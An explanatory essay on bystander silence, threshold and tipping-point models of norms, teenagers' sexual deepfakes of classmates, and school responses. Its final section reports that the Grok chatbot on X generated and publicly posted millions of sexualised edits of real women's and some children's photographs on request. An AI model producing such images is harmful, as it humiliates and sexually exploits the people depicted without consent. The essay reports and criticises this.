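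Online witnesses are separated, like the students in the seizure experiment. But they can see that nobody has replied, much as the people in the smoke-filled room could see that nobody else was reacting. This silence is misleading because a member who is asleep, one who is horrified and one who has already complained to the university all look the same in the chat. Any laughing emojis are easier to notice than the silence.

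Witnesses still care when they are remote. In two experiments, *The Impact of Cyber-Ostracism on Bystanders' Helping Behavior Among Undergraduates* found that undergraduates who saw someone being left out online became more helpful towards that person. However, research reviewed in *Leveraging AI for Direct Bystander Intervention Against Cyberbullying* (Qin, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that only a minority of witnesses to online bullying intervene, and that those who do are much more likely to flag or report a post than to comfort the victim or confront the bully in public.

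Qin and colleagues describe work in which Dominic DiFranzo and others changed a social media interface to emphasise how many people had seen a post and to make users more visible to one another, which led more people to report bullying. In the seizure experiment, by contrast, a larger audience made people less likely to help. The difference is probably accountability, because a student alone in a booth could fail to help without anyone knowing, while a user who is visible to others has a reputation to protect. Such designs have done much less to get people to speak up in public.

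Qin and colleagues thought that many witnesses were stuck at the fourth step, wanting to help but not knowing what to write. They built a tool that lets a witness choose an emoji, such as a sympathetic or an angry face, and then uses AI to write a reply that fits the conversation. In an experiment with 90 people on a purpose-built social media site, participants who had the tool comforted victims and confronted bullies more often than those without it. They also felt more able to help and less anxious about it, though some disliked losing their own voice in the replies. The bullying was scripted, and no participant had to face the bully at school the next day, so the experiment is better evidence about the difficulty of finding words than about fear of retaliation.

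Private reporting avoids much of that fear, which lowers *c* in the volunteer's dilemma. But witnesses can't see one another's reports, so each can still suppose that somebody else has reported it. If five of the eleven students who saw the deepfake report it, the other six see a chat in which nobody objected, and their beliefs about what the group accepts don't change. A notice in the chat that the picture came down after several members complained would show them that others objected, without naming anyone.

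## The naming experiment: how a minority changes a convention

A notice that several members had complained could also prompt others to speak up, because people differ in how many others must act before they will. The sociologist Mark Granovetter built a theory on that difference in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He defined a person's *threshold* as the number or share of a group that must do something before that person joins in, the point at which the benefits of joining start to outweigh the drawbacks for that person.

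### One person's threshold

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. One has a threshold of 0 and will break a window even if nobody else does. Another has a threshold of 1, another of 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 join.

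If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first window still breaks, but nobody will join a lone rioter, so the riot ends there. A newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as respectable citizens with one troublemaker among them, although the two crowds are almost identical. Granovetter argues that what a group does is a poor guide to what its members want.

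He suggested that "helping thresholds" could describe bystanders too. Suppose the nine students who find the deepfake vile have thresholds for objecting that run from 0 to 8. The student with threshold 0 objects, and the other eight follow in turn. But if the student with threshold 1 instead needs two others to speak first, the poster hears only one complaint. This can happen even if all nine know one another's opinions.

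The general rule is short. If *r*(*t*) is the share of the group that has joined by time *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, then:

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

The process stops where *F*(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter applied the rule to 100 people whose thresholds averaged 25 and followed a bell curve. When the thresholds were tightly bunched, at most about six people rioted. Once their standard deviation passed about 12.2, nearly everyone did, although the average was still 25.

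Chance also matters. Suppose crowds of 100 form at random in a large city where every threshold from 0 to 99 per cent is equally common. About 37 per cent of the crowds will have no instigator, and another 14 per cent will have one instigator but nobody willing to be second, so about half the crowds will produce at most one rioter. Two classes in the same school could likewise respond differently to the same picture by chance alone.

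Friendship can also change the outcome. Someone with a threshold of 50 per cent stays out when 48 of 100 people are rioting. But if 20 of the 100 are her friends, 15 of those friends are rioting and she counts each friend twice, her weighted count is 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and she joins.

Granovetter took people's thresholds as given. idw's *Why Some People Change Only When Enough Others Do* (2026) describes how a team including the business scientist Radu Tanase estimated these thresholds from people's choices about new energy policies and apps. The team then used real social networks to simulate different ways of choosing the first adopters.

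### A face and a name

In an experiment, researchers can vary the size of a minority and keep the rest the same, which they can't do with past protests. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) used this approach in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30.

Everyone in a group saw a picture of the same face. In each round, a computer paired the members at random, and both partners typed a name for the face at the same time. Each earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't, although nobody's total could fall below zero. They then saw the name their partner had typed and moved on to another partner. They did not know who their partners were or how many people were in the group. They earned nothing extra for agreement across the group, but every group settled on one name.

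The researchers treated the name as established once at most two participants were using anything else. At that point, planted members, who in most groups had typed nothing so far, all began entering the same new name, such as "Mary", and continued until the end. The other participants could not tell who was planted.

The experiment used five pairs of groups. In each pair, the planted minority made up less than 25 per cent of one group and between 25 and 31 per cent of the other. All five smaller minorities failed to change the convention. Some participants tried the new name but went back to the old one, and by the last round an average of 6 per cent of the participants who weren't planted were using it. All five larger minorities won over most of their group. Uptake was between 72 and 100 per cent where the minority made up 25 to 27 per cent of the group, and complete where it made up 31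 per cent. In one pair, the failed and successful minorities differed by one person.

The largest minority that failed to change the convention made up 21 per cent of its group. The results from ten groups therefore place the tipping point between 21 and 25 per cent in these conditions. The more exact figures come from a model.

### Where the 25 per cent comes from

In the model, each person remembers the last *M* names they heard. At each encounter, the speaker says the name that appears most often in their memory, and the listener stores it and forgets the oldest name in their own memory. Committed members always say the new name, while everyone else starts with a memory full of the old one.

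Centola and colleagues estimated the memory length, *M*, by testing how well different values predicted participants' choices. A value of about 12 predicted roughly 80 per cent of the choices. In simulations with that value, the new name took over once the committed minority passed 24.2 per cent of the group.

Wyse and Foxall (2024), in *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions*, analysed the same model with equations. Their approach makes it possible to find the tipping point by hand when people remember only three names. Let *C* be the committed share of the group and *r* the share of all spoken names that are new. An ordinary member says the new name if at least two of the last three names she heard were new, which has a probability of:

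3*r*²(1 − *r*) + *r*³ = 3*r*² − 2*r*³

The new name's share of everything people say is then *C* + (1 − *C*)(3*r*² − 2*r*³). The group stops changing when this equals *r*, which for any *r* below 1 simplifies to:

*C*/(1 − *C*) = *r* − 2*r*²

The right-hand side is never larger than 1/8, which it reaches when *r* is 1/4. If *C*/(1 − *C*) is more than 1/8, so that *C* is more than 1/9 (about 11 per cent), the group keeps changing until everyone has switched. With 10 per cent committed, the change stops when *r* is 1/6, and the share of ordinary members using the new name at any moment never rises above about 7 per cent. With 12 per cent committed, the share keeps rising until the old name is gone.

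The same calculation for a memory of 12 gives 24.2 per cent, which agrees with the simulations. A longer memory makes an old convention harder to overturn because a chance run of "Mary" can easily fill most of a memory of 3 but seldom most of a memory of 12. In Centola and colleagues' simulations with a memory of 100, the minority had to be 40 per cent to overturn the convention. A student chat with years of habit should therefore be harder to change than one that began last week.

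Group size matters much less. The tipping point was 24.2 per cent in every simulated population from 1,000 to 100,000 people. In a small group, each person is a large share of the total, so in a group of 20 a minority can be four people (20 per cent) or five (25 per cent) but nothing in between. Luck also plays a larger part in small groups, and the length of play matters too. The experimental groups played for an average of 45 rounds, and in simulations of that length a minority of between 25 and 30 per cent did not always win. In the chat of twelve, three students make up exactly 25 per cent, so under the model they could win but are not certain to.

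### What the naming game leaves out

Participants had no inherent reason, financial or moral, to prefer one name for the face over another. Centola and colleagues used simulations to explore what happens when people do have a preference. Each simulated person multiplied the value they placed on each name by the share of recent encounters in which they had heard it, then chose the name with the higher result. Someone who values the old name twice as much as the new one will switch only after hearing the new one in more than two thirds of recent encounters.

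A large enough minority can still change a convention even if people prefer the old one. Sloane's University of Pennsylvania press release, *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, gives the impression that the researchers tested this by doubling and tripling real payments, but the paper's supplement describes only simulations. Centola and colleagues say that a bias towards the old convention calls for only a marginally larger minority, but that can hold only for a mild bias. By the equations above, a two-to-one preference for the old name raises the tipping point from 24 to about 43 per cent, while a two-to-one preference for the new name lowers it to less than 10 per cent.

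*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), a study of AI agents that played a naming game, reports that a larger committed minority was needed to dislodge names the agents tended to favour. One population dropped a name it disfavoured without any committed minority.

The minority in the experiment also never gave up, because its members were following instructions. A volunteer in their place would have lost 10 cents in most of the early rounds and might well have gone back to the old name. The other participants couldn't mock or exclude the minority's members, or remember who they were, whereas a student who objects to every deepfake in a chat has to do so under her own name and keep seeing the others in class.

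Centola and colleagues do not expect the 25 per cent tipping point to hold everywhere. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) gives a range of 3.5 to 40 per cent for earlier estimates. Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues reviewed the research in *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks* (2025) and found that tipping usually happened at around 25 per cent where social conditions allowed it, within a range of 10 to 43 per cent. They add that it may not happen at all where people resist.

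### Groups stuck with a norm they dislike

A group can keep a norm even when its members know that the group dislikes it. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020; final version 2021) describes an experiment that created this situation in a laboratory at the University of California, San Diego. The researchers divided 1,020 students into 54 groups, nearly all of 20 people. In each period, a computer paired the students at random and each chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. Then the students' payoffs began to switch, one person at a time, until everyone would have earned more if the whole group had moved to green.

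Students who did not match their partner paid a penalty, which was larger when more of the group chose the other colour, so the first to switch from blue paid the most. Everybody knew how preferences were changing and how fast, so pluralistic ignorance could not explain a failure to switch.

Let *b* be the gain from choosing the preferred colour and *p* the maximum penalty. When a share *f* of the group has moved to green, choosing green costs *p*(1 − 2*f*) more in expected penalties than choosing blue. Moving pays as soon as *b* is larger than that, which puts the tipping threshold at:

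*f* = 0.5 − 0.5*b*/*p*

If the gain is 14 per cent of the penalty, the threshold is 43 per cent of the group. If the gain is 40 per cent of the penalty, the threshold falls to 30 per cent. Some people will move earlier because they believe their example will speed up the change. Andreoni and colleagues took these people into account and predicted that groups would almost always change if the threshold was below 35 per cent, and that the chance of change would quickly fall to zero above that level.

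| Condition | Tipping threshold | Groups that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger gain from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Members set the penalties | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of members' preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for leading the change | 43% | 3 of 6 |
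| Instant information on others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of the 24 groups in the first four conditions. In the baseline groups, no more than a fifth of the students ever chose green, even when almost all of them would have been better off if everyone had chosen it.

The condition in which students set the penalties themselves is the closest to informal sanction. They could have set low penalties for being different, but they raised them over time. VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change* explains that students who still preferred blue began by setting high penalties for leaving it. Students who preferred green then did the same to avoid the losses of a messy transition, especially after losing a lot to mismatches themselves. Informal sanction can thus protect a norm that hardly anyone still wants.

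The poll's success suggests that a poll could help the student chat too, though somebody would still have to object first. Everyone would learn at once that the others want change, and that they all know it. In the working paper, the poll and the public information together changed nine of the twelve groups, while VoxEU's article puts the total at ten. Instant information about what others were choosing, however, discouraged early movers, apparently because they quickly saw that nearly everyone was still choosing blue. Members of a group chat get much the same information about who has objected.

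Students who switched early tended to be more tolerant of risk and to dislike conformity more. Most of them would have earned more if the whole group had stayed with blue, even in groups that did change. The financial stakes were small, since students earned about $36 a session on average, and they did not risk friendships by switching.

### When the choice marks a side

Ehret, Constantino and colleagues (2022), in *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, kept the money the same and changed only the labels on two buttons. Between late October and mid-December 2020, around the American presidential election, they ran a matching game with groups of twelve, each made up entirely of Democrats or entirely of Republicans. After they excluded groups that lost too many members, 805 people in 68 groups remained.

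Each player earned 200 points for matching a partner and 50 for not matching. After a group had settled on one option, the researchers changed the payoffs for a random half of its members, who would now earn 350 points for choosing the other option, whatever their partner did. In some groups the options were the symbols @ and #, and in others they were partisan pictures of a triumphant Trump and a triumphant Biden.

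When the options were neutral symbols, the change spread well beyond the people the researchers had paid to make it. By the final period, about 94 per cent of the paid half and 76 per cent of the others were choosing the new option. When the options were partisan pictures, the figures were 66 and 22 per cent. About a third of the people who could have had a guaranteed 350 points turned them down for 200 at most. The partisan groups had settled on their first norm faster than the neutral ones, with every Republican group choosing Trump and every Democratic group choosing Biden. Afterwards they remained divided and lost money because partners often failed to match.

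People who felt more strongly about the two parties or candidates were less likely to switch, but only when the buttons showed the pictures. This suggests that loyalties formed outside the game explain much of the difference. Ehret and colleagues recommend weakening the link between a behaviour and a group's identity before trying to change the behaviour, though they know of little evidence on how to do this.

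The study implies that if members of an online community come to see making fake nudes, or defending others' right to make them, as a mark of belonging, a critical mass of critics may never form there, and outside criticism may make members more attached to the practice. But the game measured a preference for a picture on a button, and a community's attachment to its habits could be much stronger or much weaker.

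### Minorities that spread misuse

The naming model works the same way whether the new convention is better or worse than the old one. Centola and colleagues mention bullying in adolescent chat groups and standards of civility on Facebook as areas where a small minority might shift what people accept. They also cite research on the "50 Cent Party", people the Chinese government encourages to join social media discussions anonymously and steer them towards national pride and away from complaints. Sloane's press release gives trolling and public outbursts of racism as further examples.

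Three regular posters of sexual deepfakes in the student chat would be as committed as the planted players. Even two may be enough, because everyone in the model speaks equally often, whereas two enthusiastic posters in a real chat can easily produce a quarter of what the others see. A few objectors who answer every picture also have more influence than their number suggests, but they have to be as persistent as the posters.

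Misuse can spread without a critical mass if it benefits users whatever others do, as when students hand in essays written by a chatbot. Political campaigns may be similarly tempted to use AI-generated advertisements when they see rivals do so. The number of other users still matters in these cases because it affects how much criticism each user can expect.

### Why a norm that needs enforcing is harder to restore

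A naming convention enforces itself because anyone who uses the wrong name for the face loses money at once, without anyone having to confront them. Once a new name has taken over, it would survive even if the original minority left. A norm against sexual deepfakes is different because the person who posts one may enjoy doing so, and faces consequences only if someone else is willing to object. Objecting tends to become harder as violations become more common.

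*Conditions for the Emergence of Shared Norms in Populations with Incompatible Preferences* includes a model of this decline in the willingness to punish. If *N* is the share of people around a person who break that person's norm, the strength of the punishment they impose is:

*C*(*N*) = *C*₀(1 − *N*)⁴[2 − (1 − *N*)²]²

Here *C*₀ is the strongest punishment anyone would impose. The formula is an assumption, chosen to fit psychological findings that social pressure increases with conformity, and nobody measured it in a group chat. For the twelve students, it gives a punishment of 95 per cent of *C*₀ when one of them posts deepfakes, 65 per cent when three do, 19 per cent when six do and about 1 per cent when nine do.

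Under these assumptions, the group becomes less able to enforce the norm as more members break it. Early on, one or two objections may stop the poster, since he can expect the others to join in. Once half the members post such pictures, an objector has fewer possible allies and faces six people who may turn on her. Restoring the norm then takes people who will keep objecting, even though it leaves them worse off, until others feel safe enough to join them.

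A norm against deepfakes also has to meet a higher standard. A name for a face works well for nearly everybody once 90 per cent of a group use it, but if 90 per cent of a class refrain from making deepfakes of their classmates, the remaining few can still humiliate many people. A minority of objectors that reached critical mass and won over most of the chat might still not protect the woman in the picture. To stop the last one or two posters, she may need someone who will act no matter how few others object, such as a university official with the power to discipline them.

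## Sexual deepfakes of classmates

The student chat in the earlier examples is fictional, but teenagers do make sexual deepfakes of people they know. According to Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), boys at Westfield High School in New Jersey made fake nude images of more than 30 girls at the school in October 2023. The United States treats such images of anyone under 18 as child sexual abuse material and treats making them as a felony. Classmates can curb the practice only if most of them object to it and some act on their objections.

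### How many teenagers do it

Common Sense Media, an American organisation that studies children's use of media and technology, surveyed 1,314 people aged 13 to 17 in November and December 2025. Forty-four per cent had seen sexual content that they believed was made with AI, mostly by accident. About a quarter of those, or roughly one in ten of all respondents, had seen such content depicting themselves or someone they knew. Eight per cent had made AI sexual content, and 13 per cent knew somebody who had. Boys were more likely than girls to have made it (11 per cent against 4 per cent). Nine per cent had shared it, and private group chats were among the most common places for sharing.

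Common Sense Media's figures also include AI sexual images of fictional characters and images that teenagers made of themselves. Among those who had made AI sexual content or knew somebody who had, 63 per cent said it showed themselves or people they knew. The share of teenagers who admit to making a sexual deepfake of a classmate must therefore be lower than 8 per cent, though the survey doesn't show how much lower. Some teenagers probably didn't admit to it. In *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes — they're making them*, Fowler (2026) reports that Supreet Mann, who led the research, believes the findings may be too low. Teenagers in two small focus groups said the figures matched what they saw among their peers or seemed low.

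For *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), Thorn, an American organisation that works against the sexual exploitation of children, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 about fake nudes of real people. Two per cent, or 24 respondents, said they had made one of somebody else, and 6 per cent said somebody had made one of them. Twelve per cent personally knew someone who, while under 18, had made or passed on fake nudes of a minor.

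Thorn's surveys don't yet show whether the practice is spreading. In 2023, 11 per cent of 1,040 children aged 9 to 17 believed that friends or classmates had used AI to make nudes of other children, and another 10 per cent preferred not to say. The 11 per cent is close to the later 12 per cent, but the later survey covered older people and asked whom they personally knew. The 2025 edition of the annual survey of children, *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), reports deepfakes mainly as part of a broader measure of sexual experiences online.

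*Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (Steel, 2026) reports much higher figures from a January 2025 survey of 557 Americans aged 13 to 17. Fifty-five per cent said they had used a "nudification" tool, software that produces fake nudes of real people, to make an image of themselves. Thirty-six per cent said somebody had made such an image of them without their consent.

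| Survey | Respondents | Had made images | Had been depicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn | 1,200 aged 13–20 | 2% (fake nudes of someone else) | 6% |
| Steel | 557 aged 13–17 | 55% (fake nudes of themselves) | 36% (without consent) |
| Common Sense Media | 1,314 aged 13–17 | 8% (any AI sexual content) | About 5% (had seen AI sexual content of themselves) |

Some of the gap comes from wording, because Thorn's 2 per cent leaves out images that people made of themselves. But Common Sense Media's 8 per cent includes them and is still far below 55 per cent. Thorn's question about being a target was also much like Steel's, but its figure was a sixth as high.

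The sample probably accounts for most of the rest. A survey company showed Steel's questions to 9,098 parents on its panel, and only 967 agreed to let their child take part. Steel acknowledges that the children of parents who refused may differ from those who took part. Parents who knew that their child had been a target, for example, may have been more willing to consent. Of the 936 young people who agreed to answer, 264 gave an age outside 13 to 17. Steel excluded them, but so many wrong ages cast doubt on who the remaining respondents were. Common Sense Media also used volunteer panels and needed parents' consent, but its sample was larger and it weighted the answers to match census data.

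The two lower estimates are the better guide, and by those estimates only a minority of students do this. But a minority can still do great harm. In a school of 1,000 students, 2 per cent is 20 people, and Fowler describes a case in Iowa in which a group of boys targeted about 50 classmates.

### What teenagers think of it

Common Sense Media asked the 586 teenagers who had seen AI sexual content whether it should be illegal to make it of someone without their permission. Eighty-two per cent agreed and 6 per cent disagreed. Seventy-two per cent of girls agreed strongly, compared with 57 per cent of boys. Thorn asked its whole sample about harm, and 84 per cent said that fake nudes harm the person they depict. Among the rest, the most common reason for doubting the harm was that the images aren't real.

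Common Sense Media also found that 23 per cent of the teenagers who had seen AI sexual content thought it less harmful than real pornography because "no one gets hurt". The statement doesn't mention real people or consent, so those who agreed may have been thinking of cartoon characters. Thorn's question is a better measure of tolerance because it specified real people. In response, 16 per cent said that the images were harmless or that the harm depended on the situation.

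Adults disapproved of similar abuse before AI image tools were widely available. In *Preventing image-based abuse in Australia* (Flynn, Cama and Scott 2022), 245 Australian adults rated, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether taking, sharing, uploading or threatening to share an intimate image without consent should be a crime. Average ratings ranged from 4.5 to 4.8. Two thirds of the respondents were women, and women wanted slightly stricter laws than men did.

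People who disapprove of making such images may still tolerate looking at them. PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* describes a study by Rebecca Umbach, Nicola Henry and others of AI-generated sexual images in three regions. Women were far more likely than men to feel empathy for the person in the image and disgust at its creator. The researchers concluded that efforts to stop people making the images should be paired with efforts against the "seeming normalization" of viewing them.

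### Do teenagers misjudge one another?

If most teenagers disapprove, their silence could be pluralistic ignorance, but only if they also underestimate how many others disapprove. Common Sense Media and Steel asked teenagers about their own attitudes and what their peers do, but not what their peers approve of. The surveys therefore don't show whether teenagers underestimate their peers' disapproval.

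Two thirds of the teenagers who had seen AI sexual content told Common Sense Media that "most teens" don't understand its implications. Many of them evidently think their peers take the matter less seriously than they do, although someone can misunderstand the consequences of a fake nude and still think it wrong. Thorn's latest survey found that 23 per cent of teenagers considered it normal for people their age to share nudes with each other, about twice the share who had done so. That is weaker evidence of how teenagers think their peers view deepfakes, because it concerns real pictures that people share of themselves, and "normal" can mean either common or acceptable.

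The most suggestive evidence is how teenagers react when they come across AI sexual content. Common Sense Media found that 48 per cent typically try to forget about it and move on, 42 per cent block or unfollow the person who shared it and 30 per cent report it to the platform. Classmates can see none of these reactions. A 17-year-old girl in a focus group said that she ignored the images because "I don't want to give it attention." A 15-year-old boy said that he didn't see many people reporting them. The girl keeps quiet because she disapproves, but the boy cannot tell that from people's silence, much as Princeton students misread one another's drinking.

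A school could test this cheaply using the Princeton studies' method. It would ask students anonymously whether they object to sexual deepfakes of classmates, and then what share of their year they think objects. If students underestimate that share, the school could tell them the true figure, preferably in small groups of people who know one another.

Figures about behaviour can backfire, as they did with the Californian electricity users, so a teacher should not warn an assembly that 55 per cent of teenagers have used a nudification tool. The evidence for that figure is also weak. It would be safer to tell students that fewer than one teenager in ten admits to having made AI sexual content.

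### What witnesses say they would do

Students who know their classmates agree with them may still leave it to someone else to act. *Who Intervenes and When?* (2025), which surveyed 1,095 undergraduates about the sharing of sexual images without consent, notes that little research has examined what bystanders do in these cases. Most existing research concerns real images and adults.

In *Situational facilitators and barriers of bystander intervention intent in image-based sexual abuse*, Mainwaring, Scott and Gabbert (2026) ran three experiments with British residents aged 18 to 39. Each participant read one short story and rated how likely they would be to take various actions, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely).

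In the first experiment, 126 participants read a story in which someone on a train tries to take an intimate picture of another passenger without consent. They read that they were the only witness, that the other witnesses were friends with one another, or that the others were strangers to one another. The number and kind of witnesses made no clear difference to what participants said they would do.

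This result doesn't rule out a bystander effect. The story left out how the other witnesses reacted, whereas the people in Latané and Darley's smoke-filled room could see two other people staying calm. Each version of the story also had only 42 readers, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect as modest as the average in Fischer and colleagues' review.

The second experiment had 125 participants. In its stories, a friend sends the participant a nude picture of the friend's partner. In some versions the partner had taken the picture, and in others the friend had taken it secretly. The partner was either a friend of the participant or a stranger. The third experiment also had 125 participants. In its stories, a friend tells the participant that the friend's partner is threatening to post a nude picture of the friend on social media. The stories varied in who had taken the picture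 and whether the participant was friends with the partner.

The table lists the differences that were unlikely to be due to chance. The last column shows the share of the variation in people's answers that each difference accounted for, leaving aside the other factor in the experiment.

| Comparison | Action | Average likelihood | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim took the picture / friend took it secretly | Challenge the person who sent it | 5.79 / 6.32 | 6% |
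| Victim took the picture / friend took it secretly | Support the victim | 2.77 / 3.53 | 5% |
| Victim is a stranger / a friend | Support the victim | 2.84 / 3.44 | 3% |
| Person making the threat is a stranger / a friend | Challenge them | 3.75 / 5.63 | 23% |
| Person making the threat is a stranger / a friend | Turn to the authorities, for example the police | 5.50 / 5.06 | 4% |

The only large effect is that of friendship on challenging the person who made the threat. Mainwaring and colleagues did not adjust for the number of comparisons they made, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

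The large effect matters for schools, where witnesses often know the person who made the image. It suggests that they would be fairly willing to tell him to stop, an informal sanction. They may be a little less willing to involve the authorities. Mainwaring and colleagues suggest that people hold back from official action against a friend because the consequences are harsher and could end the friendship. Both fears could be stronger when the friend is a classmate who may have committed a felony.

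Participants in the second experiment also felt less responsible for helping when the victim had taken the picture. This feeling statistically accounted for their weaker intentions to help, whereas blame and empathy did not. But Mainwaring and colleagues measured everything in one sitting, so they can't be sure that participants felt less responsible before they became less willing to help. The target of a sexual deepfake did not take the picture, so witnesses lose that excuse for not helping. They may instead excuse themselves because the picture is fake, but the experiments did not test this.

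### What witnesses did

Participants in the second experiment rated their likelihood of challenging the sender at about 6 out of 7 on average. Intentions like these are a poor guide to behaviour. In a 2017 American survey that Flynn and colleagues cite, 60 per cent of adults thought people who witness online harassment should step in, but only 30 per cent said they had done so.

Thorn found a similar gap for deepfakes. Among teenagers who had never been targets, 72 per cent expected that they would tell a parent or trusted adult if it happened to them, while 48 per cent of those who had been targets had told one. The number of targets was small and the two figures come from different people, but the difference is large.

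Flynn and colleagues asked their Australian respondents what they did the last time they witnessed somebody take, share or threaten to share an intimate image without consent. Of the 149 who described an incident, 68 (46 per cent) said or did something. More than half of those 68 confronted the perpetrator, half told a friend, relative or colleague, and nearly half supported the victim. Ten reported the perpetrator to the police or another official and five to the platform, so at most about one witness in ten reported the perpetrator to any of these.

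Confronting the perpetrator seemed to work better when witnesses did it with someone else. Thirteen of the 17 who had done this thought it had helped, compared with 20 of the 38 who had confronted the perpetrator alone. Only two of the ten who had flagged the content to a platform thought that had helped. These groups are very small, but the results fit the idea that an objector with a visible ally is harder to dismiss.

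Witnesses who did nothing most often said they weren't comfortable acting or didn't feel it was their responsibility. Men were more likely than women to say they had thought the situation harmless. Some of these men seem to have failed at the second of Latané and Darley's five steps, recognising a problem, while other witnesses recognised it but didn't take responsibility or didn't act.

Flynn and colleagues also found a hint that some witnesses underestimate how much their friends would support them. Of the witnesses who had acted, 85 per cent had received support from friends or believed they would, while 67 per cent of those who had not acted thought friends would have supported them. Flynn and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that people misjudge the norms around stepping in. Another explanation is that people with loyal friends are more willing to act, and a survey taken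 at one moment can't distinguish between the two.

### Teaching people not to make or watch them

*Deepfake/Real Harms* tested a short online programme meant to change the behaviour of potential perpetrators and viewers. It took about ten minutes and used three short stories designed to increase empathy for victims and correct myths, such as the belief that a sexual deepfake does no harm because it isn't real. In three experiments with 1,628 people in total, including groups with high rates of perpetration, the programme reduced belief in the myths and partly reduced intentions to watch, share or create sexual deepfakes. The reduction in intentions to watch was still detectable at follow-ups one week to one month later.

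This is promising for such a short programme, and the researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. But they measured beliefs and intentions, and a school most needs to know whether fewer students go on to make or share the images. The lasting effect on watching is still useful, because viewers give people a reason to post. The programme also targets private attitudes, and most teenagers already disapprove, so it may help most with the minority who don't, if they take it seriously.

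Researchers at University College Cork in Ireland launched the programme in January 2026, according to the university's *World first tool reduces harmful engagement with AI generated explicit images* (2026). They had tried it on adults and university students, and the university's *Our Intervention* describes a trial in secondary schools as still to come. Steel recommends starting before the age of 13, because 13-year-olds in that survey reported about as much use as 17-year-olds. The doubts about Steel's sample weaken this argument, but the research on new students at Princeton gives some support to teaching children before they settle into a norm.

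Adults have said little to teenagers about the subject. Only 20 per cent of the teenagers in Common Sense Media's survey had discussed AI sexual content with a trusted adult, and 34 per cent wanted to but didn't know how to start.

### How schools have responded

Education won't reach every student, but a school can discipline those who make the images anyway. In the Westfield case, according to Common Sense Media, only one of the boys received a temporary suspension. The girls described the humiliation of still attending classes with the boys who had made the images. Other students could see that the boys faced little punishment, which may have weakened the norm as much as classmates staying silent in a group chat would.

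Common Sense Media reports that a Louisiana middle school expelled a girl for starting a fight with a boy whom she accused of making fake nudes of her and her friends. Schools have good reason to punish fighting, but expulsion hurt her more than any reproach from classmates would have hurt him. Students who see a target expelled after confronting the suspected maker learn that confrontation is dangerous, and may conclude that the school will not deal with the images either.

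A school also has to hear about the images before it can act. Of the teenagers who had seen AI sexual content, 13 per cent would feel comfortable talking to a school counsellor or teacher if it disturbed them, compared with 48 per cent for close friends. Nineteen per cent would talk to nobody. Of all the teenagers, 53 per cent said they would be more likely to tell a trusted adult if they knew the adult wouldn't blame them. Common Sense Media advises schools to agree on a procedure before an incident happens, and to tell students in advance that nobody will judge them for coming forward.

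A friend may be the first to hear about a deepfake, so students need to know which staff member to tell. Several students can then report it together, which spreads the risk of retaliation and may make them less reluctant to turn in someone they know. The school can move the student who made the deepfake to another class so that the target doesn't have to leave. In the Iowa case that Fowler describes, one girl found the boys' glances in the corridors so disturbing that she eventually switched to online school.

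## Grok on X: sexualised images requested in public

Classmates who make a sexual deepfake usually do so in private and show it to people they know. Around the start of 2026, a great many people publicly asked for such images from Grok, a chatbot on the social network X. Grok is made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which owned X at the time. Any user can mention Grok's public account in a reply to someone else's post, and its answer, including any picture, appears publicly in the same thread.

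### From one-click editing to the first restrictions

Grok's image tool surged in popularity on 29 December 2025, shortly after Musk announced that users could edit pictures on X with one click, according to *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that researches online hate and disinformation. Users began asking Grok to edit real photographs of women, and some of children, to undress them or show them in bikinis and sexual poses.

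Conger, Freedman and Thompson report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026), a *New York Times* investigation, that interest surged after Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that, and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January.

Condemnation grew as the images spread. On 5 January one woman publicly demanded the deletion of a sexualised picture of herself that she had never agreed to. X's safety account had already warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026), which put the responsibility on users. On 6 January X's head of product announced record engagement on the platform and did not mention the images.

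X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users on 8 January (the Center gives the date as 9 January). On 14 January it announced technical measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Between those two dates Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10 per cent of X's worldwide revenue. The same month, Indonesia blocked Grok, India ordered X to review the chatbot's technology and governance, and France widened an existing investigation of X, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

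### One public act instead of four steps

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou explain in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) that people who wanted to make and spread a sexual deepfake used to have to find a tool, obtain a picture of the target, generate the fake in private and publish it somewhere else. On X, they could do all of this with a single reply to Grok under a woman's photograph.

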